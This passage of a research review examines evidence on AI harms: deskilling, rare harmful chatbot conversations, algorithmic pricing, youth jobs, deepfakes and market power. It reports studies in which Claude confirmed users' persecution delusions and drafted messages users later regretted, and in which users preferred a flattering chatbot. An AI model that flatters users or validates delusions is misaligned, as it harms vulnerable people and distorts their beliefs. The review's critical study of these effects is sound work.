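This is little evidence for a claim about medicine in general. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on loss of skill, the Polish one. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, found that trainees who learned with AI later performed better on measures of quality.

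### Answers without practice

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave a randomly chosen group of people an AI assistant while they worked through fraction problems, then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the final three problems, compared with 74% in the control group, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations.

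Much of that gap probably came from a flaw in the design. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only six of 191 from the AI group, where weaker participants could pass by copying the AI's answers. The researchers noticed the problem and ran a second experiment with 667 people, testing basic skill before anyone used the AI. The scores were then 71% and 77%, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. People in the AI group still skipped slightly more problems, but that difference was no longer significant.

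The remaining effect is evidence that AI help can reduce people's performance a few minutes later. This may be only because people who copy answers miss practice, in which case an hour of practising fractions would presumably restore their performance.

Liu and colleagues also report that the losses were concentrated among people who asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. But participants chose how to use the assistant. The 37 who said they hadn't used it scored 89%, well above the control group's 77%. The assistant is unlikely to have raised their scores if they didn't use it, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, although the short initial test had found no significant difference. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been weaker from the start.

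### Rare harms and large numbers

All these experiments compare averages, which can hide serious harm to a few people. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for rare harms in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used AI models to identify conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. In some of these, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word.

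The most common severe pattern was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of actions that conflicted with the user's own values in 0.018% of conversations, about one in 5,600. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the figure that Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, that would mean

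$$100{,}000{,}000\times 0.00018=18{,}000\text{ conversations a day.}$$

A typical trial would miss this. If 1,000 people each had 20 conversations, we would expect three or four of the 20,000 conversations to show the pattern. If each of those lowered a different person's well-being by three points on a seven-point scale, a disaster for that person, the group's average would fall by about 0.01 points. Ibrahim and colleagues needed a difference of 0.19 points to get a significant result in a trial of similar size. A trial could therefore find no average effect even if thousands of people were being badly hurt every day.

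The figure of 18,000 counts conversations, not victims, and one person might account for ten of them. The harm could be anything from an embarrassing text message to the end of a marriage. The rate comes from Claude, where about 40% of conversations concern software development. Fewer than 1% of those showed moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot that people use mostly for personal matters could have a much higher rate.

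Estimates for rare categories are also sensitive to small classification errors. If the AI classifier wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but a moderate case rated as severe counts as agreement on that test. Harm can also be undercounted, because the initial screening missed about 10% of relevant conversations and many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice never go back to tell it. Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound, which is reasonable if false alarms are rare.

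The deeper problem is that a transcript can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone with the delusion that their family is spying on them might have found the same encouragement on an internet forum, or might have talked to a sister who persuaded them to see a doctor. A transcript can show that the chatbot agreed with the delusion, which is a good enough reason to fix the chatbot even if nobody knows how much harm it caused.

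### Self-reports, old models and private logs

Most of the studies of chatbots and relationships rely on what people say about themselves. The studies of doctors and fractions have the advantage of measuring performance directly. User satisfaction is a particularly poor guide to harm. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles of chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. A company that judged harm by user ratings could therefore count potentially harmful conversations among its best.

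Short trials can overstate some effects and miss others. If the trial by Kirk and colleagues had stopped after one session, its results would have overstated the lasting appeal of a warm chatbot and missed the sadness at the end. Most of the trials lasted two to four weeks, but some people have now used chatbots for years.

AI products also change faster than journals publish. The Polish data were more than three years old when they appeared. Kirk and colleagues offer a partial solution, because they varied a single trait, warmth, by known amounts. They also scored 100 models for warmth and found that newer models tended to be warmer. The typical 2025 model fell between their neutral and warmest versions. A researcher could score next year's model on the same scale and roughly predict its effects without waiting for a new trial. The prediction would be wrong if the new model differed in some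 other way that mattered, such as remembering conversations for years.

Usually, only the company that runs a chatbot can study its conversations. The Claude study had four authors, two of whom worked at Anthropic. The team published its classification instructions, so another company could repeat the analysis on its own logs, but outsiders can't check the original conversations. OpenAI's estimates of suicidal conversations have the same limitation. A company also decides which analyses to publish.

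### From an effect to net harm

An effect on one outcome doesn't settle whether a system does more harm than good. Suppose AI raises a doctor's detection rate from 28% to 32% when it is on, but dependence lowers the rate to 22% when it is off. If the AI is on for a share $s$ of examinations, patients do better overall when

$$32s+22(1-s)>28,\quad\text{so}\quad s>0.6.$$

With these invented figures, a hospital that used the system for nine examinations in ten would find more growths despite the loss of skill, but one that used it every other day would find fewer. The Norwegian results look better than this for inexperienced doctors, who improved while using the AI and showed no clear loss of skill afterwards.

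Losing a skill may not matter if nobody needs it again. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The loss matters more for a doctor whose software could fail or a pupil who needs fractions to learn algebra.

Trials of companion chatbots provide little evidence that a few weeks of use either makes the average person lonelier or cures loneliness. This weakens the case for assuming that every user is harmed. But *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes earlier research as mixed and concludes that the effects depend on people's circumstances and how they use the chatbot. Heavy users with few friends could be worse off while others benefit slightly.

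### The data these studies need

For a trial to be convincing, researchers need to measure outcomes before people start using the system, choose at random who gets it, and record what the comparison group does instead. They should also record how much each person uses the system and which version they have. To learn whether heavy use causes harm, they would have to vary the amount of use at random, for instance by giving some people a daily limit. They should measure at least some outcomes outside the conversation, using test scores, for example, or friends' reports of how often they see the person. They should also follow up after people lose access to the system, because a temporary loss of skill calls for a different response from a permanent one.

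Measuring rare harms requires far more data. To estimate a rate of one in 5,600 to within about 20%, researchers would need around half a million conversations, so in practice they would need a company's logs. To learn whether those conversations affected users' lives, they would also have to contact some of the users, with their consent, and compare them with similar people who had a different version of the chatbot. A company could do this by giving a safer version to a random group of users, then asking that group and a group with the usual version the same questions six months later.

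## Economic data on prices and jobs

If software for setting petrol prices adds two cents per litre, a driver who buys 1,000 litres a year loses €20 and will almost certainly never find out, because the sign at the station shows only the price with the software. Across 10 million such drivers, the loss is €200 million a year, but an incident database may well have no entry for it, because there was no sudden event and none of the drivers knew they had anything to complain about. Similarly, a graduate who can't find a job can't know whether employers would have hired more people if chatbots didn't exist.

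Economists look for these losses by comparing groups of sellers or workers in price and payroll records.

### Difference-in-differences

A petrol station's margin is what it charges for fuel minus what the fuel costs it. Imagine that some stations buy pricing software and others don't, and that their average margins per litre change like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stations that adopted the software | 10 cents | 13 cents | +3 cents |
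| Other stations | 10 cents | 11 cents | +1 cent |

It would be a mistake to attribute all three cents to the software, because margins also rose by a cent at stations without it. Subtracting one change from the other gives the estimated effect:

$$(13-10)-(11-10)=2\text{ cents}$$

This method is called difference-in-differences. The two groups can start at different levels, but the estimate is right only if their margins would have changed by the same amount without the software. Researchers can't test that directly. Checking whether their margins moved together in earlier years helps but isn't conclusive. If the adopters' margins had already been growing a cent faster over periods of the same length, the software would probably explain only one of the two cents.

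The estimate can also be wrong if the software affects the comparison group. A station without it might raise its price because the station across the road has done so. If every station's margin would have stayed at 10 cents without the software, its true effect is three cents at the adopters and one cent at the others. The method understates the first effect and leaves out the second. The same problem affects research on rents and jobs.

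### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to margins, but they didn't know which stations had bought the software or when. They inferred this from structural breaks in the price data, which are dates when a station's pricing behaviour changes abruptly. A station that suddenly started changing its prices many more times a day would be a likely adopter. Most of the breaks came around the time the software became widely available, which supports the inference. Some stations are probably still misclassified, since a new manager could also change how a station sets prices.

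Stations also choose whether to adopt the software. An owner who expects a new housing estate nearby might adopt it and would have raised prices anyway. The researchers therefore used adoption by the headquarters of each station's brand as an instrument, meaning something that makes a station more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to its local market. This works if the headquarters' decision affects a station's margins only through the software. It would fail if the brand had launched a popular loyalty card at the same time.

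In a 2020 working paper on German gas stations, Assad and colleagues found that adopting algorithmic pricing software raised margins, but only at stations with local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software, but rose 28% when both did.

This pattern is probably more informative than the 28%. If the software were just better at predicting demand, a station with no competitors should have benefited too. An increase only where both rivals use the software suggests that they were competing less. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, concluded that adoption "may have softened competition". This could have happened without the owners agreeing to keep prices high, because each station's software might have learned that a rival would match any price cut within minutes, making cuts unprofitable. Whether the owners agreed matters in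 court, because agreements are much easier to deal with under competition law than two programs that separately learn to keep prices high.

A 28% increase in the margin is also much smaller than a 28% increase in the price. If a litre costs €1.70 and the margin is 10 cents, the increase adds 2.8 cents, or less than 2%, to the price, which few drivers would notice.

### Rents and RealPage

Many American landlords use software from RealPage that recommends how much to charge tenants. The US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that landlords shared confidential data through the software and that this helped them raise rents together instead of competing. The two sides announced a settlement in November 2025. According to Rico (2025), it included no damages or admission of wrongdoing.

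RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. ProPublica reports that the company will also stop surveying the market for such data. CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* adds that some of RealPage's training data must be at least a year old, that landlords must opt in before the software can accept its own recommendations automatically, and that a court monitor will check compliance.

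In the federal case, a judge approved a settlement with the landlord Greystar in March 2026, according to Fowler's *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (2026). RealPage's own settlement won approval in May, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), although the article's summary calls the approval preliminary. *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (Mealey's, 2026) reports a final judgment on another landlord, LivCor, by the start of July. The RealPage settlement did not end lawsuits by state attorneys general or a class action in Tennessee.

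None of these settlements established that the software raised rents, or by how much. *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, by the law firm Taft, advises landlords that they can carry on "mostly with business as usual". If that is right, rents may hardly change, either because the confidential data never affected them much or because the software can work just as well without the data.

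Comparing buildings that use the software with buildings that don't would have both problems with difference-in-differences. Landlords may be more eager to buy it in cities where rents are already rising. If most of the large buildings in a city charge more, some tenants will look elsewhere and push up rents in the other buildings too. Comparing whole cities would capture the second effect, but cities differ in many more ways than buildings on the same street do.

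The settlement makes it possible to test whether the confidential data were raising rents. If they were, rents in buildings that use RealPage should fall relative to rents in other buildings once the software stops using those data. The timing depends on a court case rather than on conditions in any one city, so this would be a better test than most. It could still miss effects that spread to all the buildings in a city.

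### Young workers in American payroll records

The main dispute about AI and jobs is also largely about which groups to compare. On one side, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. Its sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The study divides occupations into fifths by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, and follows employment from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2026.

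Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed occupations is therefore at

$$\frac{1-0.11}{1+0.10}\approx0.81$$

of the level it would have reached by keeping pace with the other occupations, a shortfall of 19%. The same measure gave 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth still grew by about 4%, so the data do not show mass job losses. Employers hired fewer young people, but they did not get rid of more of them.

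The best evidence that AI is responsible for falling employment among young workers comes from how people use it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly have the chatbot Claude do tasks for them, but not where people mostly use it to help with their own work. The link between automation and lower employment weakened with workers' age. The gap between the two groups of occupations remained outside technology firms, and also after adjustment for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates.

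Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the 19% as a description, not as an estimate of what AI caused, and they give good reasons for caution.

The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations falls from 18 percentage points to nine after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees, which is higher in exposed occupations. It is hard to say which figure is better. The adjustment is right to remove the effect of the pandemic if it damaged recent graduates' education. But if AI hurts graduates by replacing the kind of knowledge they learned at university, the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect.

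The trends also began to diverge before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, then fell about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain, which leaves about 17 to explain. Remote work is another possible explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it made little difference, but they report that Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job advertisements, found that it explained much of the pattern.

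Finally, ADP's data overrepresent large firms and workers in exposed occupations compared with the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, with a 95% interval from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 1.1. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its survey. The 19% is therefore a poor estimate for the United States as a whole, although the decline in white-collar industries looks real.

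### Danish employers that adopted chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had data on who had adopted AI, which the American study lacked. In late 2024, working with Statistics Denmark, they surveyed people in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

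Chatbot users earned 4% to 9% more than similar people who didn't use chatbots and whose employers didn't encourage it. But they already earned more before ChatGPT existed. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared changes in earnings instead of levels, and their confidence intervals ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 2% in either direction. They found the same for people who used chatbots every day and for people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

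They then compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with workplaces that didn't. Young people's share of jobs had fallen in several of the 11 occupations, as in the United States, but it had fallen no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The largest decline consistent with the data was about 0.33 percentage points. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so their policies could explain at most

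$$0.43\times0.33\approx0.14\text{ percentage points}$$

of a total decline of about 0.6, or roughly a quarter.

This calculation assumes that AI didn't affect the workplaces in the comparison group. Humlum and Vestergaard use the term "missing intercept" for the effect that such a comparison can't detect. They argue that it is small, partly because the 11 occupations kept a stable 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark. The stable share is good evidence against a large loss across these occupations, but young people hold only about 8% of the jobs, so even a steep fall in their employment would barely change the total.

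They also point out that 99.5% of non-users said chatbots hadn't affected their earnings. This is weaker evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, people may find it hard to judge what they would have earned otherwise. The survey also went only to people already working in these occupations, so it left out graduates who hadn't been hired.

### How both studies could be right

| | United States | Denmark |
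|---|---|---|
| Data end in | June 2026 | December 2024 |
| Main outcomes | Number of young employees | Earnings, hours and young people's share of jobs |
| Groups compared | More and less exposed occupations | Adopters and non-adopters in the same occupation |
| Main result | 19% shortfall | Close to zero |

Different comparison groups could produce this difference without an error in either study. For example, two accountancy firms might each have 100 junior staff. One adopts chatbots and cuts its junior staff to 80. The other expects to adopt them, so it stops replacing juniors who leave and also ends up with 80. A landscaping firm keeps its 100 young gardeners. Comparing the accountants with the gardeners shows a 20% fall, while comparing the two accountancy firms shows no difference.

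The numbers would look the same if AI had no effect and demand for accountants had fallen for other reasons. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the decline in Denmark may be due to the economy or to hiring freezes in anticipation of AI. In the second case, graduates would still have lost jobs because of AI, even if the employers never bought any.

The Danish records also stop before most of the growth in the gap between the most and least exposed fifths in the American data, which widened from about 13 points in 2024 to about 20 by mid-2026. Adoption in 2024 was often fairly limited, and even at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied one and trained people to use it, only 28% of workers used one every day.

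Humlum and Vestergaard provide strong evidence that, by the end of 2024, chatbots had had little effect on the pay or hours of people who already had jobs. Their results are much less informative about graduates looking for a first job in 2026, for whom the American study is more relevant. That study makes AI a plausible cause of part of the gap, though nobody yet knows how much.

### Call centres and missing office jobs

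Studies of single industries can help, because they compare workers whose jobs are more alike. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that the number of call centre workers worldwide has fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, the only such declines since 2009. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to move with other office and administrative work. After ChatGPT appeared, it stalled or fell while the rest of white-collar work kept growing.

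This comparison is an informal version of difference-in-differences, and the close match in earlier years makes it fairly persuasive. Other changes that affect only call centres, such as customers switching to apps, could still explain some of the fall. AI could also increase demand for customer support agents by making them more productive, as an AI assistant did in research described by Fortune.

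A much larger estimate, based on a weaker comparison, comes from a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in Irwin and Brown (2026), *1m+ missing jobs*. The report found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. The expected number, about 33.4 million, comes from extending the trend of 2005 to 2019. There is no comparison group, so the result depends entirely on that trend. If the assumed annual growth after 2019 were half a percentage point lower, the shortfall would be only about 0.4 million. The report says that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

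### When an economic loss is a harm

A measured change in prices or jobs usually leaves some people worse off and others better off. Suppose a petrol station would have sold 100,000 litres a month at a margin of 11 cents. With the software, its margin is 13 cents and it sells 98,000 litres:

| | Drivers | Station owner |
|---|---|---|
| Two cents more on 98,000 litres | −€1,960 | +€1,960 |
| 2,000 litres no longer sold | −€20 | −€220 |
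| Total | −€1,980 | +€1,740 |

The €1,960 is a transfer from the drivers to the owner. The €20 is a rough estimate of what drivers lose by giving up trips that were worth slightly more to them than the old price. The total loss is €240 if everyone is counted and €1,980 if only drivers are. Which figure measures the harm depends on whether drivers were entitled to the price that competition would have given them, and better data would not settle that. Competition law largely treats buyers as entitled to that price, so tenants can have a good case against landlords even if the landlords gained almost as much as the tenants lost.

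Job losses raise the question of whether gains to some people can justify losses to others. Suppose a bank replaces 500 call centre agents with a chatbot. Each agent loses €5,000 before finding other work, and 10 million customers each save €1 in fees. The customers gain €10 million in total and the agents lose €2.5 million. Some economists would call this an improvement because the customers could fully compensate the agents and still gain €7.5 million. The agents could fairly object that nobody has offered to compensate them. Fewer people would think the trade worthwhile if the savings went to the bank's shareholders or to a few AI companies instead. If they went to the AI companies, the trade would also affect who holds power.

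How much the agents lose depends on what they do next. Revelio Labs found that half of the call centre workers in middle-income countries who changed jobs moved to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved to technical support, customer success or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. The earnings of Danish chatbot users who switched occupations grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but people often switch because they have found a better-paid job.

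Economic data can also establish a loss without identifying who suffered it. If employers hire 1,000 fewer graduates because of AI and 20,000 apply, no record shows which 1,000 would otherwise have got jobs.

Different institutions decide which losses count. Courts and competition authorities can rule that a price rise was unlawful. No such body usually rules on a job that an employer never created, so governments and voters decide whether that loss counts. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, thinks governments should put full employment ahead of cash payments to people who lose their jobs. This view makes most sense if losing work is a harm that money can't fully repair.

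### Who holds the data

To study how pricing software affects prices, researchers need frequent records of what each seller charged, what its supplies cost, who its competitors were and when it adopted the software. The companies that sell the software know the adoption dates, but Assad and colleagues had to infer them. Landlords and RealPage have the leases. Outsiders can collect advertised rents, but these may leave out discounts and what existing tenants pay.

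To measure how AI affects jobs, researchers need each worker's age, occupation, employer, pay and hours, and each employer's use of AI. No source described here has all of this for the United States. The payroll company ADP has timely records for millions of people. It doesn't let researchers publish those records, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish monthly results by occupation. ADP also hides the names of firms, so they couldn't match each firm's employment to its use of AI. AI companies have data on how people use their products, but not on whom employers would have hired without AI.

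Denmark comes closest, because its statistics office can link survey answers to official employment records for the same person. Repeating the survey with data up to 2026 would show whether the near-zero results have lasted. Researchers should also ask employers that haven't adopted AI whether they are hiring fewer young people because they expect to adopt it. A comparison between adopters and non-adopters is most likely to miss this effect.

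## Evidence on trust and the distribution of power

Some harms come from how people respond to AI. Suppose somebody posts a fake video of a mayor taking a bribe, and some viewers believe it. Journalists expose the fake, and many more people learn how convincing fakes can be. A year later, a genuine recording shows a different mayor taking a bribe. He calls it a deepfake, and he keeps his job if enough voters believe him.

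The lost trust in genuine recordings is a secondary effect, meaning a change that follows from how people and institutions respond to AI or its harms. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the second mayor's advantage the "liar's dividend". No single method can observe the whole chain:

| Link | Methods that can observe it |
|---|---|
| A fake video deceives some viewers | Incident records show that the video existed; experiments measure how many people believe it |
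| Other people hear about fakes and start to doubt recordings | Experiments and repeated surveys |
| A politician dismisses a genuine recording | News reports and court records |
| Voters forgive the politician | Experiments |
| Trust in the media falls over several years | Surveys that follow the same people |

Incident databases are likely to miss the third link, because no AI system is involved when a politician lies about an ordinary recording. Company filings are also of little help, because companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for only 2% of social system harms.

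*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how the Sudanese politician Ardol dismissed a recording that investigators later confirmed was genuine. "It is now easy to imitate anyone's voice, even those who are deceased," he wrote. His claim seems to have fooled fewer people than an actual deepfake in the same study, and many people judged it by his bad reputation. Dismissing real evidence as fake doesn't depend on AI. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos".

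### Does a false denial work?

Early research on political deepfakes mostly examined whether they deceive people. In 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick argued that the greater danger might be uncertainty, which could lower trust in news on social media. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested what happens when politicians exploit that uncertainty.

They ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant saw a report of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The report was a text for 11,820 participants and a video for the other 3,467. In four of the experiments, the politician then either said nothing or falsely claimed that the story was fake. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what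 is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

Against written reports, both versions of the false denial raised support for the politician, by 0.17 standard deviations with the appeal to uncertainty and 0.21 with the attack on opponents. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false denial. Even voters from the other party became more supportive.

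Against video, the denials failed to raise support in three of four tests. The exception was the denial that attacked opponents in the November 2022 experiment, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Participants in that experiment knew more about deepfakes than those in the 2021 experiment, but they also answered just after an election, when party loyalties may have been stronger. Schiff and colleagues couldn't tell which difference explained the result.

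The results for written reports are weaker evidence about AI than they may seem, because politicians denied scandals long before deepfakes existed. The dividend from fakes is only what a claim of misinformation adds to a plain denial. In one experiment that compared the two, the claim of misinformation raised support by 0.06 standard deviations more than a plain denial did, which was not statistically significant (the figures imply a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.15). Much of the benefit may therefore come simply from denying the story. But plain denials may have become more believable now that people know about fakes, which this experiment couldn't test.

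Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a more worrying result for video. In a German online study in early 2024, 182 people, most of them students, watched genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology. They were also more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video.

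This result conflicts less with the American experiments than it appears to, because the comparison was different. Grohmann and colleagues compared false claims with an apology, whereas Schiff and colleagues compared denials of videos with silence and had no apology for videos. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work has admitted it, which probably damages their reputation as a leader. A false claim could therefore easily do better than an apology but no better than silence. Grohmann and colleagues also estimated that doubt about the video accounted for 0.20 of the 1.22 points, or about a sixth of the effect. Repeating their experiment with a silent politician would show whether false claims now work against video.

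Claiming that a genuine recording is fake may be useful even if nobody believes the claim. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander who tells an international criminal court that a recording of an unlawful order is a voice clone. The judges might reject the claim, but prosecutors could have to spend months proving that the recording is genuine. This extra work would not appear in a survey of public opinion, but it would appear in court records as additional hearings and expert reports.

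Deepfakes can harm a politician's reputation even when viewers realise they are fake, according to PsyPost's description of a 2021 experiment with over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands.

### Justified and excessive distrust

A fall in trust is not always a harm. If half of the political recordings online were fake, people would be wrong to believe them all. Distrust is excessive when someone doubts a recording more than the evidence warrants.

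*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a problem in probability. Suppose a share $p$ of political recordings are synthetic. A detector catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of genuine ones. A share $c$ of genuine recordings also carry a digital signature that a forger can't copy. If a recording has no signature and passes the detector, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is genuine:

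$$P(\text{genuine})=\frac{(1-p)(1-c)(1-f)}{(1-p)(1-c)(1-f)+p(1-s)}$$

The justified level of doubt is one minus this. With invented values of 20% for the share of fakes and 5% for false alarms, it would be:

| Genuine recordings with a signature | Detector catches 90% of fakes | Detector catches 50% of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 12% |
| 90% | 21% | 57% |

Someone who thinks an unsigned recording has a 40% chance of being fake is far too suspicious in the top row and too trusting in the bottom right. Detectors also tend to get worse as generators improve, so the right amount of doubt changes over time. Signatures protect people who use them but make everyone else's recordings less believable. A witness who films a real crime on an old phone could have good reason to fear that nobody would believe the recording. Other evidence, such as a second witness, would reduce how much doubt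 is justified in every cell.

Some evidence suggests that people already doubt real news photos too much. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) had 2,870 British adults read the same article from a reputable website with either a news agency's photo or a closely matched AI image. When the images had no credit or label, 47.2% of readers said the real photo was AI-generated and 45.8% said the AI image was, so readers couldn't tell the two apart. Adding the agency's name to the real photo only reduced the share who called it AI to 42.9%.

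Almost half seems far too high for a news photo on this kind of site. But the question allowed only "yes" or "no", so some of those people were probably guessing. Asking whether an image is AI-generated may also make people suspicious of a photo they would otherwise have accepted.

People who thought the image was AI-generated were also about ten percentage points less likely to sign up for the website's newsletter, even when the photo was real. Adena and colleagues interpret this as a penalty for using AI. However, they randomised the images but not people's beliefs about them. They also asked about AI after people had decided whether to sign up, so readers who already disliked the site may have been more likely to call its photo fake. Average sign-up rates differed little across the four versions, from 36.5% to 39.3%.

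Doubt can also spread from fake videos to real ones. Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts feared campaign advertisements would have this effect before the American midterms. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 100 people in which one group watched clearly labelled AI-generated videos and the other watched human-made videos. Both groups then watched human-made videos. The first group doubted these more and felt less confident in their judgements, so labelling fakes may not be enough to protect trust in genuine footage. The sample is small, and the experiment doesn't show whether the doubt would last until the next day.

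More suspicion can sometimes benefit reliable news organisations. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* describes a field experiment in which the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung showed randomly chosen readers how hard it is to distinguish real images from AI-generated ones. Their trust in news, including the newspaper, fell by 0.1 standard deviations. But they visited its digital content 2.5% more often immediately afterwards, and after five months the rate at which subscribers left was about a third lower.

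These readers seem to have responded sensibly by relying more on a source they considered better than the alternatives. A survey that measured only trust would have recorded the same change as damage. The result may not apply to people who trust no newspaper, and general suspicion could harm them most.

### What surveys of trust can add

Experiments measure the effect of one image or statement, but the larger worry is the effect of thousands over several years. In the American experiments, none of the false denials reduced trust in the media compared with silence, though Schiff and colleagues note that repeated denials might.

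The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its annual report on digital news. Trust in news was 37%, its lowest level since the series began in 2015, and had fallen in 29 of the markets, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. The fall is evidence of a problem for journalism, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause. Politicians' attacks on the press or worse journalism could produce the same trend.

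The trend in trust depends on whether a survey asks about news overall or about particular outlets. In the Philippines, which had one of the sharpest falls, only 28% of people trusted news overall. Vera Files reports that most individual news brands there still scored between the high 50s and mid-60s, and had moved by no more than about three points in a year. People can therefore become more suspicious of "the news" while their opinion of the outlets they know changes little. This looks more like caution about unfamiliar sources than a general collapse of trust, although most of the brands also lost three to ten points over a longer period.

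A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, can help establish which change came first. *Re-assessing the Dynamics of News Use and Trust* questioned 1,294 people four times around the 2022 French election. The analysis separated lasting differences between people from changes in the same person, and found that trust in a source led people to use it more. The study wasn't about AI, but researchers could use the design to test whether people lose trust after seeing deepfakes or distrustful people notice more of them. A common cause could still explain both the loss of trust and the noticing of more deepfakes.

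### Measuring who has power

Researchers can measure some conditions that give companies or governments power over other people. One is market concentration. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use, adds up the squares of each firm's percentage share and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Suppose ten companies each sell a tenth of all chatbot subscriptions. The index is 1,000, which suggests healthy competition. But if all ten rent their computers from four firms that own 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the capacity, the index for capacity is

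$$40^2+30^2+20^2+10^2=3{,}000.$$

The largest chip owner could then raise costs for many chatbot companies, or refuse to serve them, even if it sold no chatbot subscriptions itself. Measuring this power requires data on both who owns the chips and who controls their use, since a long lease may transfer much of the control.

A news outlet's dependence on a supplier is different from the supplier's market share. To measure it, we need to know what the outlet would lose if the supplier changed its terms. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that 54% of people in the Reuters Institute's survey get news through social media and video networks, and 10% through AI chatbots. These figures measure reach across many companies, and someone who uses a chatbot for news may also read two newspapers. The traffic that Turkish news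 sites lost when Google changed its search results is a much more direct measure of dependence.

The same test works for governments, where a useful measure would be how long a public body takes to replace a supplier after discovering a serious fault. For the British police's biased face search software, the delay was at least 15 months. Dependence on the supplier may not explain all of it, because forces also wanted to keep a setting that gave them more leads.

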